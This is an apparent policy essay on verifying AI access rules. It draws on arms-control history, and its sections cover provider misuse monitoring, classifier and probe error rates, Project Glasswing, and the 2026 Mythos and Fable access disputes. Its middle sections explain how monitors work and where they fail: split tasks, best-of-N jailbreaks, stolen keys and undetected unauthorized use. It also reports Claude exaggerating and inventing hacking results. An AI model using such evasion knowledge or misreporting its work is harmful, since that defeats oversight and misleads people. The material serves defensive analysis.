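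The investigations were more promising than the visits. Lacey objected that delays would give a cheat time to clean up. That is a serious problem when the evidence is inside a laboratory, but much less so when the evidence is an outbreak, as Meselson's team showed in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union might have refused an investigation in 1979, but it would then have had to explain both the refusal and the deaths.

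More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had spoken in favour of Tóth's text, according to Pearson and colleagues. Some delegates wanted to continue without the United States. But the need for consensus brought the talks to a halt, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025).

### Talks about more talks

Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group, which also works by consensus, hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but when its December session closed, members had agreed on only about half of the final report.

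CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports a clear consensus among members in February that a conference in 2027 should create another group, devoted to compliance and verification. The United States wanted the new group's discussions to concentrate on the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons, but many other delegations wanted a wider scope. Delegations were also split on whether all verification measures must be legally binding.

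By the end of the August session, negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the report's text, at least informally, including almost all the points on what the verification talks might cover. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) adds that legally binding measures were still unresolved, and that the agreement is provisional until the members accept the whole report. The group had five working days left, scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Export controls, which had also divided negotiators in 2001, were still deeply contested, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Even if the group succeeds, it will have produced only a forum for discussing verification, 55 years after governments signed the ban.

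### Cover for a cheat, or a norm worth having?

The Soviet programme is the obvious argument against an unverifiable ban. A government could join, be seen as law-abiding and make the weapons anyway. Leonard called a convention without verification "a kind of open invitation".

But the convention did not create the imbalance between the Soviet Union and the United States. The Soviet Union would probably have had biological weapons without it, and the United States had given up its own before the treaty. The treaty could have done harm by making Western governments too trusting, but the United States was openly questioning the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk by 1980.

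Without verification, honest members also could not prove that they were complying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. Soviet officials who believed this could see their own work as a necessary response.

The case for the ban is that biological weapons spread less widely than many people had feared. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, gives the convention much of the credit. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the working group in December 2026 that the treaty had helped prevent catastrophe for more than 50 years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

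It is hard to tell how much of this restraint the convention caused. Nixon's decision shows that a government could have reasons to give up the weapons without a treaty, and some programmes may have stayed secret. Still, the ban was probably better than none. It placed little burden on honest members and made a secret programme a breach of international law, and Russia eventually had to admit to such a breach. But it would be a mistake to treat membership as evidence of compliance.

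This is some support for making rules that nobody can fully verify, but it is not evidence against the strict rule for AI access. The convention let every country with a brewery or a vaccine plant keep the means of making biological weapons and banned only their misuse, whereas the strict rule would withhold the capability itself. A closer parallel to the convention is an AI developer that releases a dangerous model to everyone, forbids attacks in its terms of use and cannot detect them.

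## Hosted AI models and what their providers can see

OpenAI was in roughly that position in 2019, though with a much less dangerous model. Its language model GPT-2 could write passable English, and the company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Once OpenAI published the model, it would have no way to watch for such misuse.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

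OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) conceded that other researchers could reproduce the full model, so the delay would only provide more time. In May the company published a version with 345 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and shared the 762 million and 1.5 billion parameter versions only with partners who were helping society prepare for such models.

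When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code for this and no actual cases. That is weak evidence, because people could misuse the model on their own computers, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. It had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but judged this too inaccurate to rely on alone.

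When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the model on its own machines and let customers send it text over the internet. It did this partly because it wanted revenue and few customers could have run such a large model themselves, but it also argued that a company cannot adjust access to a published model that turns out to have harmful uses (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it launched, asking among other things how open-ended it was and who would use it. OpenAI later wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, which would have been hard to learn if the model had been running on other people's computers.

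In 2022, Shevlane based the argument for structured access partly on this service. Shevlane does not count GPT-2's release as structured access, because OpenAI withheld information for a while and then gave up control. A provider that hosts its model can monitor use, withdraw access, set conditions on who may use the model and for what, limit the number of requests, and change the rules later. It can also see the prompts that a customer's app sends to the model.

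Conditions and bans work only if the provider notices violations. Shevlane largely assumes that providers will, arguing that they can enforce their rules because they can monitor use. Researchers have since published some figures on how often providers notice misuse.

### From sign-up to suspension

Providers differ in the details, but monitoring generally involves these steps:

1. A customer opens an account. The provider records an email address, usually a payment method, and the network addresses the customer connects from. For its most dangerous models it may also check the customer's identity and purpose.
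2. Software scores each request and response for signs of forbidden use, and can block an answer before the user receives it.
3. The provider stores the conversation for a limited time. Some customers have zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider discards prompts and responses once it has processed a request.
4. Other software looks for patterns across many requests, sessions or accounts, which is known as cross-request detection. Two accounts that share a payment card may belong to the same person, for example.
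5. Staff investigate the most serious alarms and read the stored conversations.
6. If they find misuse, the provider can suspend the accounts, warn the victims, and alert the authorities and other AI companies.

The automated checks in step 2 have to take little compute, because they run on all the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a two-stage system for detecting attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that computes a score from numbers Claude already produces while writing an answer. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model trained to recognise such requests. A high rate of false alarms is acceptable in the first stage, because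 it only passes exchanges on rather than blocking them. In an earlier version of the system, the first stage passed on about 10% of the traffic.

The system scores each answer together with the question, because an answer in coded language can look harmless by itself. The two-stage design with probes uses about a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier that checks everything.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats such checks as one of several layers of protection. Developers also control who has access to their models and train them to refuse harmful requests.

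### What the provider cannot see

The provider of a hosted AI model can monitor activity on its service, much as inspectors can monitor a declared nuclear site, but it cannot monitor what happens elsewhere.

The most obvious gap is what users do with an answer. A provider may see a user develop an exploit, but not what the user does with a copy on another computer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse that the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, acknowledges this limit for propaganda campaigns. Anthropic may notice a campaign while its operators are still planning and writing, which gives the company a chance to act early. Once the campaign goes live, Anthropic can no longer see it directly and has to rely on public reporting and data from other platforms.

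Misuse is also hard to recognise when the work is divided among several providers. One Chinese company in the report ran more than 20 dating apps, where at least 25,000 real people chatted with invented ones. Claude wrote the invented people's messages, while other models suggested replies for hired staff and produced profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed that the apps were deceiving people for money.

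The provider may also be wrong about who is using an account. Criminals steal legitimate customers' access keys, and the abuse then appears under the victim's name. Anthropic found an account that was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. In such cases, the identity and payment data from step 1 describe the wrong person.

Intent is hard to judge in biology too. Anthropic found researchers using Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes, although similar work could produce weapons. It concluded that in such fields a classifier cannot both allow the beneficial uses and prevent the harmful ones. It now considers vetted access the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

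Providers therefore benefit from tips, as the IAEA does. Anthropic identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if misuse is rare enough. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to people who misuse it, and its monitor flags 95% of those accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones.

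1. The monitor flags 95 of the 100 misusers.
2. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 accounts, or about 10,000.
3. That makes about 10,100 alarms, of which fewer than one in 100 is true.

Automatically suspending every flagged account would cut off about 105 honest customers for each misuser. If the provider's staff instead spent an hour reviewing each alarm, the work would keep five or six people busy for a year.

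Now suppose that the provider offers a dangerous capability to only 10,000 accounts, with the same share of misusers and the same monitor.

| | 10 million accounts | 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 100 | 0.1 on average |
| True alarms | 95 | about 0.1 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 10 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Review time at an hour each | about 10,100 hours | about 10 hours |

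The alarms are no more accurate in the smaller group, but one person can investigate all of them in two days. This is a good argument for the proportional rule because it gives a provider a practical limit. The provider can widen access until its staff can no longer keep up with the alarms. But the smaller group is safer mainly because nine out of ten groups this size would contain no misuser, not because of the monitoring.

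The equal share of misusers is a big assumption. Vetting should lower that share, but a restricted capability might attract more determined attackers. If ten of the 10,000 accounts belonged to misusers, nearly half of the alarms would be true.

More accurate software would also help the large service, but for half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 100,000. Adding a second check is an easier way to get close to that proportion. If it confirmed 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. This estimate is optimistic, because if one check mistakes honest security research for an attack, the other may well do the same.

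Published test results can hide the problem, because test sets often contain far more misuse than real traffic. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, points out that precision, the share of flags that are correct, is a poor guide to real use when measured on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. Harm is rare in real use, so a much larger share of the flags will be wrong.

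### Measured error rates

Of these monitors, Anthropic's system for weapons-related requests has the lowest published flag rate on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran it alongside Claude, and it flagged 0.05% of the traffic, or about one exchange in 2,000. The previous version, from 2025, flagged 0.38%. These figures include any real misuse, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged can't be higher than them.

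They tested the system by asking people to try to defeat it, using eight questions about such weapons, but did not estimate what share of real misuse it catches. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight as detailed as those from an unprotected model. This is encouraging, but experts with automated tools did find such methods against an earlier two-stage version, after substantial effort.

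Cyber misuse seems harder to monitor, as expected, since attackers and maintainers ask for much the same help. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on Reflection AI's model Beam. They divided long sessions into segments, such as a single request or action, and used another language model to label each segment harmful or harmless. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful segments, but it also flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in this deliberately difficult test. It flagged only 18 (0.56%) of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

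The detection rate may overstate how well the probe works. Alfano and colleagues left out of the test any segments that the labelling model could not classify as harmful or harmless, and these are probably the hardest for a monitor too. The probe also did worse on isolated requests, catching 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagging 5.73% of the harmless ones. A stricter threshold reduced the false alarm rate to 2%, but the probe then caught 67.6% of the harmful requests.

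The same researchers replayed recorded attacks by an automated attacker that had found ways past Beam's own safeguards. Without the probe, 8.27% of all attempts had succeeded, while only 0.56% would have succeeded without triggering the probe's alarm by the end of the model's response. Even so, 16 of the 88 harmful tasks had at least one success that the probe missed. A persistent attacker needs only one success, though each failed attempt gives the provider a chance to close the account. The attacker in the test had no feedback from the probe. With feedback, it might have learned to avoid detection.

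*Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports results for a monitor for many kinds of harmful content. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of safe items, the monitor caught 93.2% of harmful responses but only 78.6% of harmful requests, and 61.1% of those about chemical weapons.

Unlike the rate in the example with 10 million accounts, none of these false-alarm rates is per account. An honest customer with many sessions is therefore more likely to trigger at least one alarm. At 0.56% per session, someone with 100 sessions would have a 43% chance of at least one false alarm if each session carried the same independent risk. In practice, the false alarms probably fall mostly on people who do security work, the people a provider most wants to help.

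Checks on single sessions can also miss a harmful project that a user spreads over many sessions. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared ways to detect such projects in 336 test scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, while their own system caught 75.0%. Their system records which components of known attacks the model has produced for a user, and raises an alarm once the user has enough components of any one attack.

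This is good evidence for cross-request detection, but the test conditions were fairly favorable. Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker used one account. They suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or network addresses, but did not test this. Experts had to list the components of each attack beforehand. The method also needs some record of earlier sessions, so it cannot work if the provider keeps none.

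### Two campaigns that Anthropic stopped partway

Error rates do not show whether a provider notices misuse before it does harm. Two of Anthropic's investigations give some idea.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, for 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators had misrepresented the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. At its peak, the group was making several requests per second, which no human operator could have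 done by hand.

By then the attackers had broken into a handful of the targets and taken passwords, system configurations and sensitive data. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. That is a long time compared with the two to six hours Claude needed to break into a database, copy its contents and sort them. There was also evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some networks, and closing Claude accounts would not end that access. Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long the company took to notice it.

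Most of the targets seem to have escaped, but monitoring was not the only reason. Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

The September 2026 report describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations by Chinese-speaking operators, two of them university students. Anthropic found several lines of work that shared tools and infrastructure, and records that let each session continue where the last had stopped. Some of the AI agents kept working while the operators were away. The company said it disrupted the operation sometime between December 2025 and August 2026, but did not disclose what first drew its attention or when.

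Before Anthropic banned their accounts, the operators had copied hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company, entered a retailer's live systems, and obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia. In a separate project, they had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and built working exploits for several families of network equipment. Anthropic also added monitoring for similar activity, but it could not take back the stolen data or the exploits.

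In both cases the ban probably protected organisations the attackers had not yet reached, but it came too late for the earlier victims. That would meet Nitze's standard if only a long campaign counted as significant, but not if a single break-in did. As with the test bans, the record also leaves out anything that went undetected.

Other cases in the report suggest that attackers are usually faster than defenders. One criminal group went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another attacker used a victim's stolen AI key for roughly three weeks, and an activist hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

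Automated checks can act sooner, at least on subjects they cover well. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, so that it spread more easily and evaded the immune system. Staff investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The company banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research.

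## Claude Mythos and access for vetted organisations

A ban comes only after the provider has found misuse, and a banned user can often return. A provider can also check its customers before giving them a dangerous capability. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

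### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public but would give selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access.

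Partners were to use the model for defence, such as by searching their own code for flaws or staging attacks on their own systems. They were also to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

The model found flaws that people had missed for decades. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as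 it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 6,202 vulnerabilities it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real and 62% as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. That figure understates their speed, because many of the reports were recent and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

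This limits what restricted access can achieve. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start and expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The head start is only useful if the fixes arrive in that time. Until the flaws are fixed, attackers also have a reason to steal each partner's list of them.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before getting access.

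Project Glasswing combined structured access with staged release, but it did not quite follow the proportional rule. Anthropic quadrupled the number of organisations with access because of what they defend, not because its monitoring had improved. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release.

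### Two weeks of unauthorised use

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. They used it regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a third-party vendor's environment. The company had no evidence that this had affected its own systems, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*.

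Anthropic had chosen the organisations carefully, but it could not tell from this who was sending the requests. The group was also hard to catch by the usual methods because its members were using the model harmlessly, to build simple websites. A classifier that looks for attempts to write exploits would not flag that. A provider can detect such users only by checking whether each one is on a list of approved people.

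Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests that it learned of the group from journalists, though this is not certain. If so, Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect two weeks of unauthorised use of its most closely guarded model, a long time when an attacker can take over a company's systems in hours. The group did no known harm only because its members did not try to.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, who said a leak was "bound to happen". Lindner reckoned that thousands of people at the partner companies had access. Simple arithmetic supports the point. Suppose each approved user independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, by carelessness or on purpose:

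| Approved users | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% |
| 75 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in. A break-in by one group of hobbyists does not prove this, although outsiders cannot rule it out.

### A rule that Anthropic could not check

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that good enough safeguards did not yet exist. Its solution was to make Fable's classifiers block far more than the dangerous requests, including many that it knew were probably harmless. It also required customers' data to be kept for 30 days.

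Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the US or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone the same day. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a specific advanced AI model.

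It did so because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and the order took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Sign-up and payment data may show roughly where a customer is, but the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Steptoe, another law firm, explains that under American export law, giving a foreign national access inside the country is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A French engineer in California would therefore have needed a licence, even if an American colleague did not.

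Many people also use Claude without their own account. Greenberg Traurig points out that requests reach the model through companies' internal tools and automated agents. Anthropic can identify the company that sends such a request, but it cannot infer the employee's citizenship from that. The same problem applied to Mythos 5, since a vetted American company may employ people from dozens of countries.

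The government's order depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic did not record. Because Anthropic could not verify who was allowed to use the models, nobody could use them, including the American defenders whom the order did not target. The effect was the same as under the strict rule. Anthropic could have collected passports in advance, but doing this for a product with hundreds of millions of users would have been slow and intrusive.

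### Was the order justified?

The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Steptoe cites an Axios report that Amazon warned the White House. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration.

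Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. When Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, all of them could write the same exploit code. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that recalling models over findings like this would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but an outside expert, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, agreed. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes Stamos as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis. He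 added that it was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the government wanted to beat China in AI.

The best defence of the order is that officials could not know on 12 June how much more the jailbreak might unlock. That uncertainty might have justified a short pause while experts tested the jailbreak, but it does not explain why the rule was based on nationality, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal.

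On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a reported 100 or so American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. This can be reasonable, because releasing a dangerous model to known users may be less risky than releasing a restricted version of it to unknown users.

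The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

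The company and the government had disagreed about whether the jailbreak mattered, with no common standard for deciding. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Nitze's phrase "militarily significant" set a similar standard for missiles, but in less detail. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first point, if Anthropic's tests were right.

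### Approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI limited a release at the government's request that month. On 26 June it announced that only customers approved by the Trump administration, about 20 at first, could use its new model GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not name the customers. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's risk threshold, but that it might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools.

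The company complied with the request but did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", and it expected a wider release within weeks. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for officials to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but the details were unfinished. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan complaining that appointees were choosing who got access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

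### A proposal to match credentials to requests

A year earlier, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) had set out a more systematic way to decide. The paper starts from questions that could be harmless or harmful depending on who asks, such as which features of a virus's surface are recognised by human antibodies. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but so might someone trying to make a virus that escapes immunity. An attacker can also invent a convincing reason for asking.

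The proposed system works as follows:

1. Experts divide a field into categories of knowledge and rate the risk of each.
2. The provider decides what proof a user needs for each category. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge needs none, gene-editing protocols need an identity check, and viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model is answering, software works out which category the answer belongs to.
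4. If the user lacks the right credential, the system refuses and explains which one is missing. In doubtful cases it may answer but keep more detailed records.

The system would make it harder to split a forbidden project into innocent-looking questions, because it would refuse those questions too unless the attacker had a real credential.

Wybitul argues that verifying users would be cheap and would affect few requests. Commercial identity checks cost under $2 per person. Even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of requests to Claude. But that figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens, so almost all the inconvenience would fall on biologists.

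Wybitul also argues that a provider can start by applying checks to requests it now refuses, so that honest users gain an option and nobody loses one. Safety need not suffer if the checks deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, but that is a demanding condition. A credential can be stolen, or its holder may turn out to be the attacker, and refusing everyone avoids both problems. The change may still be worth making despite these risks.

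Wybitul also acknowledges that linking real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance, that researchers in some countries cannot get the certificates, and that some dangerous knowledge may be indispensable for harmless work. Wybitul did not test the proposal.

### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic first looked for a way to share the benefits of Mythos 5 without giving more people direct access to it. From August, business customers could have the model scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but could not give it their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky, because a malicious user cannot steer the model towards an attack. The remaining risk is that an attacker could have somebody else's code scanned and use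 the descriptions of its flaws.

On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which removes some of the blocks on security work for users it has checked. The program now covers Mythos models and has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
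| Work it allows | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming that flaws are real | Developing exploits, authorised attacks to test a system's defences | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of a professional testing team, such as certificates or published work | Also authority to test such systems, and a reason why the tier below is not enough |
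| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without new approval for current models. All tiers prohibit activities such as extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

Several of the terms restrict who can use the model. Red Team and Specialized users must pass background checks and work on devices their organisation controls. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces on Anthropic's developer platform lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Using the program to serve customers requires separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers instruct the model themselves.

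Access keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect, must expire within seven days. From 15 December, even the lowest tier cannot use long-lived keys. In September, Anthropic described a stolen key that was used for three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that short, although a week is still plenty of time for an attack.

Limiting users at each organisation doesn't keep the total risk low when many organisations have access. By the arithmetic above, 25 users have a 2.5% chance of at least one leak, but 200 organisations with 25 users each have 5,000 users in total, so a leak is again almost certain. The security rules therefore also have to lower the risk per person. Anthropic can enforce limits on keys and user numbers with software, but it asks organisations to attest that they comply with the rules on background checks and controlled devices. As with declarations in arms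 control, the value of these attestations depends on whether anyone inspects compliance.

Members accept closer monitoring in return for fewer blocks. Anthropic stores their data to look for misuse, and by default its staff can review what the automated checks flag. But organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can join with zero data retention for their internal work. Anthropic then blocks fewer of these users' requests and has no stored conversations to search afterwards. On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, which does not yet support human review of flags, only exempt organisations can join.

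The program puts much of Wybitul's idea into practice, but one approval covers a whole range of security work, whereas Wybitul would require a separate credential for each category of knowledge. Broad access is more convenient because security work involves moving between finding, testing and fixing flaws, but it also gives a dishonest member much more to misuse.

### Who decides who is a defender?

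One objection is that a private company is deciding which organisations get a head start in defending themselves. Tech Brew, citing Axios, reported in April that Glasswing had left out CISA, the American agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, while the National Security Agency was already using the model. Anthropic did not publish a full list of partners, and it declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check whether the company had favoured its customers or backers. Amazon, a launch partner, may have been included because it is one of the world's largest hosts of other companies' software, or because it is Anthropic's main cloud computing backer.

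One reply is that somebody has to choose who gets the model if defenders are to have it and attackers are not. The software developer Willison (2026) accepted the restriction on the day of the launch, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Leaving the choice to the government is not obviously fairer. In June officials approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol without publishing criteria, which critics also faulted Anthropic for.

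This is a good argument for having a gatekeeper, but not for letting one company set the rules and apply them in private. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing, and it wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent law. Relying on outside credentials would also reduce Anthropic's discretion. The Red Team tier already accepts some, such as accreditation from recognised testing bodies, although these favour established firms over talented newcomers.

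The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives grounds for refusal. Anthropic may turn down an organisation if it cannot confirm the organisation's identity, if the organisation's main business is not defensive, or if a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria are reasonable, but they leave a lot to judgement. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the program offers no appeal to anyone outside the company.

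## The 2026 dispute over keeping customer data

Checking a customer's identity shows who should be using a model, but not what they do with it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it also made access to both models depend on monitoring. It designated them "Covered Models" and required business customers to let it keep their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days. Companies that refused could still use older Claude models. This policy closely followed the proportional rule, because Anthropic offered a more dangerous capability only where it could monitor use more closely.

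### What the rule changed

Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines a covered model as a Claude model whose abilities substantially exceed those of earlier generations and create a higher risk if misused. Anthropic added version 5.1 of both models to the list on 31 August and version 5.2 on 9 November. The rule also applies to customers who use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services.

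Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that by default no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

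According to Anthropic, the rule changed nothing for most customers. It affected only organisations with zero data retention, whose conversations Anthropic had not been storing. To use the new models, these organisations had to turn storage on, at least for a separate workspace.

### Why Anthropic wanted the conversations

Some misuse is visible only across several requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

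One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A filter that checks each request separately cannot take the other 299 into account.

This example is a weak argument for storing whole conversations. Even when a customer has zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it could notice hundreds of flags from one account without storing any of the text. Anthropic's other examples, spying and extortion campaigns, are more convincing because the operators can divide the work into tasks that look legitimate and raise few flags, as the group behind the 2025 spying campaign did. Investigators then need the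 earlier conversations to see how the tasks fit together.

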